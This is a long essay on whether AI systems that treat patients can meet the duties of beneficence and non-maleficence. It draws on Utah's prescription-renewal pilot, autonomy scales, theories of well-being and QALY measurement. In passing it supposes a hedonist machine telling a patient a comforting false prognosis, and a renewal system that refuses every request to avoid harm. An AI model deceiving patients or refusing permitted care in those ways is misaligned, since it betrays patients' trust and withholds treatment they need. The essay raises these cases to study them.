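# Whether AI systems can pursue a patient's well-being: beneficence and non-maleficence in machines that treat people

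## Beneficence, non-maleficence and machines that act on patients

Beneficence and non-maleficence are two of the basic duties of medical ethics. Beneficence is the duty to act for another person's good, which in medicine means promoting the patient's welfare. Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm, or the risk of harm, without sufficient justification. Until recently, only people decided how to treat patients, so only people could keep or break these duties. Software now suggests treatments, drafts orders and, in some places, carries out treatment decisions without a clinician approving each one. Whether such software can meet the two duties depends partly on the technical question of what engineers can specify and measure, and partly on the philosophical question of what it is to do someone good.

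Even a small medical act raises questions of both beneficence and non-maleficence. Suppose a woman has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for two years, her prescription has run out, and she asks an AI system to renew it. Utah has let the company Doctronic run such a system since January 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the system to complete eight checks before it renews a prescription. It confirms the drug and dose, establishes what condition the drug is for, asks whether it still works, screens for side effects, and looks for interactions with her other drugs. It also asks about new illnesses and laboratory tests, confirms her allergies, and reviews symptoms connected with the drug or the condition. If it finds no problem, the prescription goes to her pharmacy. Otherwise a physician takes over.

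This does not necessarily mean that the system has done her good. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that patients who keep refilling without a proper assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The tablet might be safe for her but no longer the right treatment. However, the realistic alternative may be a long wait for an appointment, with missed doses in the meantime, in which case promptly renewing a second-best drug is a real benefit. Beneficence requires the renewal to serve her better than the alternatives would. Only one of the eight checks, whether the drug still works, looks directly for benefit, while most of the others guard against harm.

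### The four principles and Ross's duties

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* rests on the principles of respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, an approach philosophers call principlism. All four apply to the renewal. Beneficence and non-maleficence concern its benefits and risks for the woman. Justice concerns who gets care at all, and Doctronic relies heavily on this principle, pointing out that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

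A patient can consent without making a fully autonomous decision. According to *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), a patient's decision is fully autonomous only if she understands her situation well enough and neither outside pressures, such as a lack of money, nor inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear, constrain her too much. A patient who accepts a machine's renewal because she cannot afford to visit a doctor has consented, but under financial pressure.

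Three of the four principles go back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that no single rule could capture morality. Ross listed seven duties instead:

- fidelity (keeping promises)
- reparation (making up for wrongs one has done)
- gratitude
- justice
- beneficence
- non-maleficence
- self-improvement

Beneficence and non-maleficence are prima facie duties, meaning that each binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. If you have promised to meet a friend and pass an injured stranger on the way, you should stop and help, even if that means breaking the promise. The promise was still a duty, so you owe your friend an apology.

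Beauchamp and Childress adopted this structure along with the duties, so their principles have no fixed order. This makes the theory believable but leaves it without a clear way to settle conflicts between duties. Ross offers little beyond intuition, and Anderson and colleagues complain that a person can then rationalise almost anything by declaring the convenient duty to be the weightier one. An experienced physician may manage with intuition, but for a machine, somebody has to replace it with a definite method.

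### Doing good and avoiding harm

Beneficence covers several tasks, and a machine may be good at one and useless at another. The first is preventing harm, as when the system notices that the woman has started a painkiller that will work against her tablet and strain her kidneys. The second is removing harm already under way. For example, some blood-pressure drugs cause a persistent cough, and the remedy is to change the drug. The Utah system can detect this harm but has to call a physician to remove it, because its agreement forbids it to alter a treatment plan. The third is providing a benefit, here a lower chance of stroke. The last is weighing benefits against drawbacks, in this case the lower chance of stroke against dizziness, expense and the nuisance of a daily pill.

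Non-maleficence requires only that we refrain from harming others, yet many ethicists consider it a stricter duty than beneficence. Anderson and colleagues give the standard reason, the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Another reason is that a physician can obey a prohibition towards everybody at once, simply by refraining, but nobody can help everybody. Accordingly, Beauchamp argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* that we must follow rules against harm impartially and that these rules can justify legal prohibitions. Rules of beneficence leave room for partiality and rarely justify punishing those who fall short. In another sense, beneficence is the harder duty because it typically demands more of us.

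Bernard Gert argued that ordinary morality contains no duty of beneficence, only an ideal that we may admire without being bound by it. But he made an exception for professional roles, such as the physician's. So even on this view, those who treat patients have a duty to help them, and a company that replaces a physician with software can hardly argue that the software only has to avoid harm.

One limit on the duty of beneficence does not apply to machines. Physicians ordinarily have no moral duty to work without protective equipment in an epidemic, because the sacrifice would be too great. Software has no life to risk, so helping costs only its owner's money, and that is a much weaker reason to withhold help than danger to the helper.

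"First, do no harm" cannot be an absolute rule, because much of medicine involves some harm. Surgeons cut people open, chemotherapy kills healthy cells along with the tumour, and the woman's tablet may make her faint when she stands up. Beauchamp, in *beneficência*, reads the physician's profession to "do no harm" as a commitment to strive for more good than the harm inflicted, which seems the only sensible reading. The phrase "without sufficient justification" in the definition of non-maleficence allows for such harm. A machine could also satisfy an absolute rule by refusing every request. A renewal system that never renewed a prescription would cause no side effects, but some of its patients would have strokes without their medication.

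### Motive and paternalism

Beneficence concerns acts, while benevolence is the motive or disposition of caring about another's good. Beauchamp notes that the two go together in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who tends a beaten stranger's wounds out of kindness. But either can occur without the other. A surgeon who operates superbly for the fee alone is beneficent without being benevolent, and a devoted relative who offers a worthless remedy is benevolent without being beneficent. If the renewal system is beneficent, it must be so because of its acts, though whether acts are enough without a motive is disputed.

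Beneficence can also go wrong when it benefits patients against their wishes. Beauchamp defines paternalism as one person intentionally overriding another's known preferences or choices, and justifying this as benefiting the other or protecting them from harm. For machines, the definition should be slightly wider and include bypassing a person's wishes, because software that never asks the woman what she wants still decides for her, even though it overrides no known preference.

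Philosophers disagree about whether paternalism is ever justified, but Beauchamp reports near-universal agreement on some minimum conditions for it. The person must face a substantial, preventable harm or loss of benefit. The intervention must be likely to work, its benefits must outweigh its risks, and it must be the least restrictive measure that would work. If the system refuses to renew the woman's prescription because her blood test is overdue, the refusal might meet the first conditions, provided the drug can damage her kidneys unnoticed. It probably fails the last one, since a 30-day supply with a test booked for next week would protect her about as well and leave her with her medicine.

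### What it is to act on a patient

The machine discussed so far issues prescriptions. Most medical AI does less, and some may soon do much more. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in November. The same woman can illustrate each level.

| Level | Example | Clinician's part |
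|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | The system displays the guideline for her drug and its known interactions | Decides and acts |
| A1: advisory decision support | The system recommends a higher dose for her | Decides and acts |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the renewal, ready to send | Approves this renewal before it goes out |
| **Case-by-case approval ends here** | | |
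| A3: bounded delegated action | The system renews her tablet by itself, within fixed rules | Does not approve this renewal |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | The system follows her readings for months and changes the dose or the drug as they change | Does not approve each change |

Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the delegation boundary. Delegation here means letting a machine carry out a treatment decision without a clinician approving that particular act. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of medical AI, similarly distinguishes between drafting orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously.

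A system's place on the scale depends mainly on who authorises the act, and cleverness has little to do with it. A brilliant diagnostic model that only gives advice stays at A1. A crude set of rules that renews prescriptions unattended is at A3. Nor does a product have one level for good, because Liu and Liu classify a particular task and action within a particular workflow. Doctronic's agreement illustrates this nicely. In the opening phase a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, which is A2. In the next phase physicians still review every renewal, but afterwards, and that makes it A3, although the software may be exactly the same. (Level numbers do not carry over between scales, either. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, level 2 is advice that a clinician must approve, roughly Liu and Liu's A1.)

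The boundary between A2 and A3 depends on whether the clinician actually reviews what they approve. A clinician who clicks "approve" four hundred times in an afternoon has formally authorised every order but may not have judged any of them. Liu and Liu require authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Utah officials have tried to write a similar standard into a draft law, according to the newsletter Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the draft, review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the output for the individual patient before it reaches them and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample would not count, nor would letting an order go ahead unless somebody stops it, or review by a clinician with too little time to judge. By that test, some systems that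 look like A2 on paper are working at A3.

How much harm a mistake does is a separate question from who approved the act. A pharmacist can cancel a wrong renewal, and the woman can stop taking the tablet, but if a robot breaks a frail patient's hip while turning her in bed, nobody can undo the injury. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, therefore argue that a machine's authority to act physically on patients should depend not only on its competence but also on whether people could recover from its plausible failures: whether they would notice the failure, could interrupt it, could reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and could count on its consequences staying within bounds. This puts non-maleficence in engineering terms, and it seems a sensible addition to the scale. Both articles are proposals, however, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether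 different people would assign the same system to the same level.

### Beneficence in guidelines for AI

Published codes of AI ethics often mention beneficence but do little to define it, so they give programmers little help in deciding what counts as a benefit. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 sets of principles from companies, governments and other bodies, and found non-maleficence in 60 and beneficence in 41. They grouped mentions of benefits, well-being, peace, social good and the common good under beneficence, a category broad enough to include both a tablet that lowers one woman's blood pressure and a treaty that prevents a war.

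The more recent literature on health care is more firmly grounded in medical ethics. Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 227 papers and sorted the patient-related issues they found under Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Every issue fitted, and they conclude that the principles can serve as a foundation for governing medical AI. That may be right, but the fit is limited support for it, because headings as broad as "beneficence" and "justice" can accommodate nearly any moral worry about a patient. Classifying a worry under one of them also doesn't produce an instruction that a machine could follow.

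Three questions therefore remain open. Can anyone specify the two duties precisely enough to build them into a machine and test them? Do measurable outcomes, such as blood pressure or survival, capture all of the patient's good or only part of it? And if a machine performs both duties well, should clinicians delegate treatment to it, so that the woman's next prescription needs no signature?

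## What counts as the patient's good

A machine that is supposed to benefit patients needs an account of what benefit is. Hospitals already record a great deal about health, but health is only part of well-being, which philosophers define as what is ultimately good for a person, not just a means to something else. In *Theory without Theories* (2021), Hawkins calls the assumption that the best thing for a patient is whatever doctors normally do in such cases "welfare medicalism". People easily make this assumption because it is so often right, but bioethics developed largely around the cases in which it is wrong.

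Dialysis in very old age can lengthen a patient's life but leave him with fewer good days. Suppose a frail man of 82 has failing kidneys. He can start dialysis, in which a machine filters his blood in three long sessions a week, or choose conservative care, which treats only his symptoms. His doctors expect him to live about 78 weeks with dialysis and 52 without. On dialysis he would have three good days a week, because the sessions take up three days and exhaustion a fourth. With conservative care he would have six.

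The figures above are invented, and the real trade-off is less clear. Healio's *Dialysis offers small survival advantage vs supportive care for patients with ESKD* (2024) covers a study of 20,440 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, with a mean age of 77.9. According to Gesund.at's *Dialyse bei Nierenversagen* (2024), starting dialysis at once gave them about one more week of life and two more weeks in a hospital or nursing home. *Value-based evaluation of dialysis versus conservative care in older patients* reports that, in a Dutch cohort of 366 patients, the survival benefit of dialysis shrank or lost statistical significance from the age of 80. Patients on conservative care had about 353 hospital-free days a year, compared with 283 for those on the dialysis pathway, though the two groups rated their quality of life about the same.

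Those patients had chosen their own treatment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The first randomised trial, which avoids this problem, followed 445 people from 31 British kidney units for an average of 4.5 years, according to the International Society of Nephrology's *Dialysis or conservative kidney management for kidney failure* (2026). Khusainov (2026) reported for the Russian site Medical Insider that preparing for dialysis and preparing for conservative care led to similar length and quality of life. But only 28% of those who prepared for dialysis started it, so the trial is better evidence about planning for dialysis than about dialysis itself. The 82-year-old's choice between a longer life and a better one is therefore an assumption, but a useful one because the theories of well-being disagree about that choice.

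### Hedonism

Hedonists believe that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Their best argument is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, and a machine could do the same. If a good day counts as 1 and a bad day as 0, conservative care gives the man 312 (52 weeks × 6 good days) and dialysis gives him 234 (78 weeks × 3 good days). Dialysis would score higher only if it left him more than four good days a week.

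The answer depends heavily on the scoring. If a bad day counts as −1, conservative care comes to 260 and dialysis to −78, which would make his life on dialysis worse than no life at all. So a hedonist machine would need data on how patients like him feel from week to week, and they might feel better than expected. *Quality of life after the initiation of dialysis or maximal conservative management*, a study of elderly patients, found that the share with anxiety or depression fell from 31% to 21% in the six months after they started dialysis.

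The standard objection comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you believed them to be real. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were. A similar worry arises in medicine, where a hedonist machine has a reason to give the man a false prognosis if it would cheer him up and he would never discover the truth.

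Simple hedonism also lets a longer life make up for almost anything. On the first scoring, six years with one good day a week would be worth exactly as much as his single year with six good days a week.

Hedonists can reply to Nozick that we enjoy our activities more if we believe they matter apart from the enjoyment, so hedonism itself can explain why the experience machine repels us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the thought experiment, which seems fair.

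### Desire theories

Desire theorists hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. This explains what is wrong with the experience machine, because someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't write one while on the machine. Economists also favored the theory because choices are easier to observe than pleasures.

A machine built on a desire theory would find out what the man wants and how strongly. Suppose that above all he wants to be at his granddaughter's wedding in fourteen months. Dialysis will probably get him there and conservative care probably won't. The machine would therefore change his treatment to dialysis, although nothing about his kidneys or his good days has changed.

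But people can want things that do them no good. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives you no pleasure, only a powerful desire for it every morning and severe suffering if you miss a dose. Because the drug is free and always available, taking it up would satisfy a great many desires, yet nobody has reason to start. Desires can also depend on ignorance. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea of life outside. The 82-year-old may be in a similar position if he has never seen a dialysis unit.

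Most desire theorists therefore count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if he knew the relevant facts. This helps in theory, but Hawkins points out that nobody knows what an omniscient version of a patient would want. Relying on reasonably informed desires is also risky, because serious illness mostly puts people in unfamiliar situations, and people are bad at predicting how they will feel in those.

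### Objective list theories

On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A typical list includes friendship, knowledge, accomplishment, autonomy, and physical and mental functioning. The main argument for such a list is that we want things because we think they are worthwhile. It would be odd, for example, to think writing a great novel worth doing only because we want to do it.

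Objective lists also deal well with people who have learned to want too little. A political prisoner who has stopped hoping for freedom would still be better off free. This matters in medicine because a frail man who expects little from life may ask for little.

A machine using an objective list would assess how much time the man would have with his family, how well he could move about, and how much control he would have over his days. It then couldn't decide whether dialysis was good for him, because dialysis gives him more time with his family but less freedom. Few objective list theorists explain how to rank the goods, or how much of each a person needs.

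Critics also find such theories elitist. It seems wrong to say that a miserable man is doing well because he has the right goods, when none of them appeals to him. One remedy is a hybrid theory, in which an item on the list benefits a person only if he enjoys or wants it. Philosophers call this link between a good and the person's attitudes "resonance". Requiring resonance makes the list more humane, but it still doesn't rank the items.

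### The debate within medical ethics

Hall argued in 2016 that a theory of well-being used in medicine must lead to a definite judgement about what to do for a particular patient, and that clinicians must be able to justify that judgement to him. The standard theories do not easily meet both requirements. If the man's good is whatever he would want if he were omniscient, his doctor still doesn't know whether to recommend dialysis. A theory that includes life on a list of goods would support dialysis, but a man who would hate the extra weeks has no reason to accept that judgement.

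In *Beneficence, Interests, and Wellbeing in Medicine*, Bester (2020) tried to build a more usable account of the patient's good from two components, the patient's objective functioning or health and the patient's own view of his good. On this account, clinicians should weigh the two against each other in each case.

DeGrazia (2020), in *Value Theory, Beneficence, and Medical Decision-Making*, replied that Bester had conflated what well-being ultimately consists in with what generally promotes it. Freedom from pain, longer life, working organs and the capacity to decide for oneself are means useful to nearly anyone, whatever their aims, and subjective and objective theorists already agree about them.

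DeGrazia also thought that Bester underrated subjective theories. Bester had suggested that a physician who insists that smoking is bad for a contented smoker must be relying on an objective standard. DeGrazia replied that a subjective theory can support the same judgment. A 20-year-old who enjoys smoking and likes defying middle-class norms will still dislike breathlessness, cancer and the expense. If she would prefer to quit once she took all this into account, smoking is bad for her by her own standards. In another of Bester's cases, a patient wants a doctor to amputate an arm because it is "filled with evil". DeGrazia answered that the belief is plainly delusional, so a sensible subjective theory doesn't have to endorse the amputation.

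DeGrazia seems right about the theory, but Bester's list of goods may still be useful to an engineer. If all sides agree that certain things nearly always help, a machine can pursue them by default. The danger is in treating these all-purpose means as the goal. The extra weeks of dialysis matter because of what the man can do with them, and scoring survival for its own sake would leave that out.

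Hawkins is more radical and would drop the three standard theories from medical ethics teaching because they are too abstract, philosophers are unlikely to agree on one soon, and many of their disputes make no difference at the bedside. Hawkins instead starts with things almost everyone agrees matter, namely happiness, suffering and "evaluative engagement" (successful involvement with the people and projects one cares about). On this approach, the better choice is the one that will have more value for the patient when he lives it, and he can be mistaken about which one that is.

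Hawkins illustrates this with Dave, a fictional hunter based on a news story. Dave falls from a tree, wakes up paralysed from the chest down, and within hours asks doctors to switch off his ventilator. The request fits values he has held for years. But many people with such injuries want to die at first and later come to value their lives, so Dave was probably making a mistake, though nobody knows how he would have felt later.

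By the same reasoning, the 82-year-old is in a better position than Dave, because he can test his guess. He could try dialysis for a month and stop if he hates it. A machine that followed Hawkins would look for reversible experiments like this before asking for a final answer.

DeGrazia later developed a full theory with Joseph Millum. In *Well-Being*, a chapter of their book on bioethics, they argue that two things are good for a person: enjoyment, and the satisfaction of "narrative-relevant" desires, meaning those that bear on the person's own life story. Both are better when they rest on reality rather than illusion. The restriction to a life story rules out trivial cases. If you hope that a stranger you met while travelling gets a job, and she does, you are no better off.

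It also allows for harms that the patient never feels. DeGrazia and Millum describe an unconscious man whom a hospital keeps on life support for months, not knowing that he had deeply wished to avoid this. They think the hospital has harmed him, which a hedonist must deny. Likewise, if the 82-year-old wants to die at home, where he dies matters even if he is unconscious by then.

DeGrazia and Millum give competent adults great authority over their own good. In their view, people get facts wrong, reason badly or act from weakness of will, but are rarely mistaken about what ultimately matters to them. Their approach and Hawkins's would both have a machine tell Dave how other people with his injury have fared, although the two sound opposed. The approaches differ over a patient who knows this, still refuses, and would probably have come to enjoy his life.

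### Levels of the patient's good

The physician Edmund Pellegrino and the philosopher David Thomasma ranked four levels of the patient's good, whereas most of these writers offer only an unranked list. The lowest level is the medical good, which is what treatment can do for body and mind. The second is the good as the patient sees it, including his plans and the burdens he will accept. The third is his good as a human being, which includes his dignity and his capacity to reason and choose. The highest is his ultimate good, which is whatever gives his life its final meaning and is religious for many people.

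When levels conflict, the higher one takes priority. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion gives up a medical good for a spiritual one, and a doctor who transfused her anyway would not serve her overall good. For the 82-year-old, cleaner blood belongs to the lowest level and his granddaughter's wedding to at least the next one up. A machine can learn only about the lowest level from laboratory results. The order is open to dispute, though, and a hedonist would see no reason to put a spiritual good above the relief of severe pain.

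### Does anyone have special insight?

The bioethicist Robert Veatch doubted that clinicians should judge the patient's good at all. As Groll explains the argument in *Medicine and Well-Being*, medical training teaches people how to treat disease, which gives them no special insight into what is good for a particular patient, whichever theory of well-being is true. Clinicians should therefore act as assistants and let patients pursue well-being by their own judgement.

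Groll thinks this goes too far. In one example, Horace Johnson, a competent 40-year-old with diabetes, may die unless surgeons remove his gangrenous toe. His doctor knows that losing a toe is better for him than dying, but this is common knowledge rather than medical expertise, so the judgement carries no medical authority. In less obvious cases, the patient usually knows more about his own goals than the clinician, who may have first seen his chart only minutes earlier.

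Veatch's argument applies to machines in one respect. No matter how much a system learns about kidneys, it will not learn from them whether a wedding is worth a hundred bad days. Groll's answer applies too, since a machine could surely have the common knowledge that a life is worth more than a toe. The point about the hurried clinician doesn't apply to software, which could talk with a patient for hours and remember all of it. If it can predict preferences reliably, which is a separate question, it might come to know the man's aims better than his kidney specialist does.

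Even perfect insight would not settle what to do if Mr Johnson refuses. Groll distinguishes authenticity, which is living by one's own values, from having the right to decide. Authenticity is plausibly part of well-being, so it belongs in an assessment of the patient's good. A refusal, however, is a demand, and a doctor who told Mr Johnson that she would factor it into her estimate of his welfare would have misunderstood him. A machine that searches for the highest score is prone to the same error, because its designers may have given it no way to treat a refusal except as one more input.

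### Benefit as real freedom

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, instead define benefit by the lives a person can choose, drawing on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum.

Let $b$ be one way of living open to the patient, described by what he can be and do: staying at home, playing cards, breathing comfortably. It depends on his resources $x$, his own characteristics $c$, the society around him $s$, and the use $f$ he makes of his resources, so that $b = f(x; s, c)$. London and Heidari then define:

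- $Q$, his freedom: all the ways of living he can achieve.
- $Q^*$, his real freedom: those in $Q$ that give him at least a minimum level $\theta$ of every basic capability, such as bodily health or affiliation with others. The function $r(b)$ rates how well a way of living does on these.
- $M(Q,v)$, his best available life plans. The function $v(b)$ gives a separate score for each of his considered goals, and a plan belongs to $M$ if no alternative in $Q$ is at least as good on every goal and better on one.

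An interaction improves a set of options $S$ into a new set $S'$, as judged by a valuation $w$, if

$$\forall b \in S\ \exists b' \in S' : w(b') \succeq w(b) \quad \text{and} \quad \exists b \in S\ \exists b' \in S' : w(b') \succ w(b).$$

A set of options improves if for every old option there is a new one at least as good, and some new option is better than some old one. An interaction is beneficial if it improves $Q$ as judged by the person's everyday preferences, $Q^*$ as judged by $r$, or $M(Q,v)$ as judged by $v$. Improving only $Q$ is a weak benefit, as when a smart speaker saves you from reaching for your phone. Meaningful benefit requires an improvement in real freedom or in life plans.

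Suppose the man has two goals, to live longer and to have good days. Dialysis then scores (78, 3) and conservative care (52, 6). Neither is better on both counts, so both belong to $M$, and the model doesn't assume how many weeks a good day is worth. If a machine arranged for a nurse to give him dialysis at home, scoring (78, 5), it would benefit him, because the new option is better than ordinary dialysis and conservative care remains available. If it booked dialysis and closed off conservative care, it would wrong him. London and Heidari count an interaction as permissible only if it leaves the person something at least as good, by his own values, as each of his best plans.

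Applied literally to $Q$, the formula can count doing nothing as an improvement. If the man already has a better and a worse option, both halves of the formula are true even when nothing changes, because every option is as good as itself and the better one beats the worse. This can't happen with $M$, where by definition no option beats another. London and Heidari offer the model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and don't intend anyone to automate it.

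Automating it would require a lot of data. A medical record covers part of $c$, such as kidney function and frailty. The machine would also need data on the man's finances, housing and family help, the distance to the clinic, and the services his health system provides. Somebody would have to set the minimum levels $\theta$, which is an ethical decision rather than a measurement. The hardest part would be determining $v$, his considered goals rather than what he wants on a bad day.

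London and Heidari also judge options before the person chooses, whereas Hawkins judges a choice by how the person's life turns out. If a machine gave Dave every option and he chose badly, the machine would pass London and Heidari's test, but on Hawkins's view Dave would still have lost something that good advice might have saved.

### What a designer can leave open

Many of these disputes make no difference to treatment. A designer doesn't have to know whether health is good in itself or only as a means, or whether we want friendship because it is good or it is good because we want it. DeGrazia and Millum find that plausible theories of well-being largely converge in practice. On all of them, suffering is bad, an informed adult's own priorities carry great weight, and relationships and normal functioning are valuable. On any of them, a machine should treat pain and recommend amputating Mr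 Johnson's toe.

Other disagreements affect the care of the 82-year-old. He should probably decline dialysis if extra weeks count only for the experiences they contain, but probably accept it if reaching the wedding counts because he wants it. Whether a machine may tell him a comforting lie, or should take into account where he dies once he is unconscious, depends on whether things he never experiences can be good or bad for him. If he makes an informed choice that he seems likely to regret, the designer has to decide whether the machine should treat that choice as good for him or try to talk him out of it.

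An advisory system can leave some of these questions to the patient. It can show him the expected weeks, the good days, and his chances of reaching the wedding and of dying at home, without weighing them against each other. A system that chooses the treatment itself has to weigh them, and using a single score such as the QALY, a year of life weighted for its quality, fixes how much each one counts before the patient has said what matters to him.

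## Measuring benefit in numbers

Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, to compare a longer life in pain with a shorter one without it. They give each state of health a weight, usually from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and multiply it by the number of years a patient spends in that state. Economists devised QALYs to help health services decide what to pay for, but a designer who needs a ready-made score for a patient's well-being will probably think of them first.

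### From a questionnaire to a weight

The EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The patient picks one of five levels for each, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (5), and the answers form a five-digit profile. Someone who has slight trouble walking, no trouble washing, moderate trouble with usual activities, moderate pain and slight anxiety has the profile 21332. There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible profiles.

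A profile describes the patient's health but doesn't measure how bad it would be to live that way. Researchers usually ask members of the general public to judge that. *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement* describes one method, the standard gamble. The respondent imagines choosing between living in a health state for life and accepting a treatment that restores full health with probability $p$ and otherwise kills her at once. The interviewer varies $p$ until she finds the two options equally good. If that happens at $p = 0.6$, the state gets a weight of 0.6, because full health counts as 1 and death as 0, so the gamble is worth $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0$. A respondent who dreads any risk of sudden death will require a higher $p$, so the weight will overstate how good she thinks the state is.

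The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The respondent compares ten years in the state with $Y$ years in full health, and the interviewer adjusts $Y$ until she finds them equally good. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* gives the formula:

$$H(Q) = \frac{L(Y)}{L(10)}$$

Here $H(Q)$ is the weight of state $Q$, and $L(T)$ is the value she puts on living for $T$ years. If she values all years equally and would accept six healthy years in place of ten years in state $Q$, the state's weight is 6/10, or 0.6. But people often care less about distant years. If she discounts the future at 5% a year, the same choice gives a weight of about 0.66, because the years she gave up were the ones she valued least. The usual calculation leaves out this discounting, so it gives the state a lower weight than she does.

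Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a severe health state. For them, the method in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If a respondent thinks five healthy years would be as good as the whole twenty, the ten bad years cancel out five of the healthy ones, so the state gets a weight of −0.5.

Asking the public about all 3,125 profiles would be impractical, so for *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Donna Rowen and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 of them, ten per person, and used a statistical model to estimate weights for the rest. The model produces a table of deductions, one for each level of each problem. If the deductions for the patient above were 0.08 for walking, 0.10 for usual activities, 0.14 for pain and 0.08 for anxiety (invented figures), his weight would be $1 - 0.40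 = 0.60$. In the actual value set, the worst profile, 55555, has a weight of −0.567.

The choice of table matters most for the sickest people. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) scored the same answers from 7,169 adults with the new UK table and an older one for England. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 and 0.885. But people who called their own health very bad averaged 0.243 on the UK table and 0.313 on the English one, and there is no external standard for deciding which is right.

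### Whose weight a machine should use

Suppose treatment A gives a patient four years of life and treatment B gives him two years of better quality. The public would weight life under A at 0.6, but the patient would weight it at only 0.4.

| | Years | Public's weight | QALYs | His weight | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 4 | 0.6 | **2.4** | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | **1.8** |

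A machine would recommend A using the public's weights and B using his. B ranks above A once his weight for A falls below $1.8/4 = 0.45$.

A health service dividing a common budget has good reason to use public weights, because the people who pay for it, and may one day need any of the treatments, should have a say in what counts as a large benefit. Even for this purpose, the weights are imperfect. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the British health economics organisation OHE, points out that the interviews behind them ask people about their own health. When researchers instead ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents put quality of life ahead of extra time.

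This argument for public weights doesn't apply when a machine advises one patient. The machine should use his own weights, since he is the one who will live with the treatment. In a case as simple as the one above, it hardly needs weights, because it can ask him whether he would rather have the four years or the two. Weights become useful when there are a dozen options with different probabilities, too many to compare in one's head. Schneider's *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* includes work on an online tool for finding out one person's own weights. Even with such a tool, the patient has to judge what living with each outcome would be like before he has experienced it.

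### The disability rating gap

People who don't have a disability or serious illness tend to rate it as worse than people who do. In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39. If treatment A were four years of dialysis, it would be worth 2.24 QALYs by the patients' rating and 1.56 by the healthy people's, so it would come out ahead of B only by the patients' rating. Albrecht and Devlieger called the wider pattern the "disability paradox". *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* reports that 54.3% of the people with moderate to serious disabilities whom Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed called their quality of life good or excellent.

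One explanation is that the patients' ratings are too high. They may be hiding how bad they feel, or comparing themselves with others who are just as ill. The opposing explanation is that people adapt to illness and healthy people don't foresee this adaptation.

In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) compared the moods of 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age and background. For a week, participants carried handheld computers that beeped at random times, and they recorded their mood at that moment, which leaves less room for an overly positive summary. On a scale from −2 to 2, the patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy group 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The healthy group expected to feel worse on dialysis than the patients did.

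This is a reason to doubt the assumption that the 82-year-old would have only three good days a week on dialysis, since outsiders tend to guess wrong about this sort of thing. But the patients were 49 on average, and only about a third of those invited took part, so the study is weak evidence about very frail people.

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, also looked for signs that patients use rating scales differently from other people. They asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The patients did not give these higher ratings, so their high ratings of their own conditions probably reflect real adaptation.

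A machine that tracked only mood would underrate the loss that illness causes, because patients can be as happy as other people and still want their health back. Loewenstein and Ubel asked colostomy patients, whose moods resembled those of other people, to imagine that they had 120 months to live. The median patient would have given up 18 of them to have normal bowels again, which implies a weight of 0.85 for life with a colostomy. Many dialysis patients would give up over half their remaining years for working kidneys.

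The gap isn't universal either. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* found that patients valued severe states of this bowel disease at 0.73 and the public at 0.65, but the two groups agreed about mild states. *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* reports that two meta-analyses reached different conclusions on whether patients' valuations differ systematically from the public's. Some people's well-being also declines for years after a disability begins, as *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* notes. A machine can reasonably tell a patient that most people adapt better than they expect, but it shouldn't promise him that he will.

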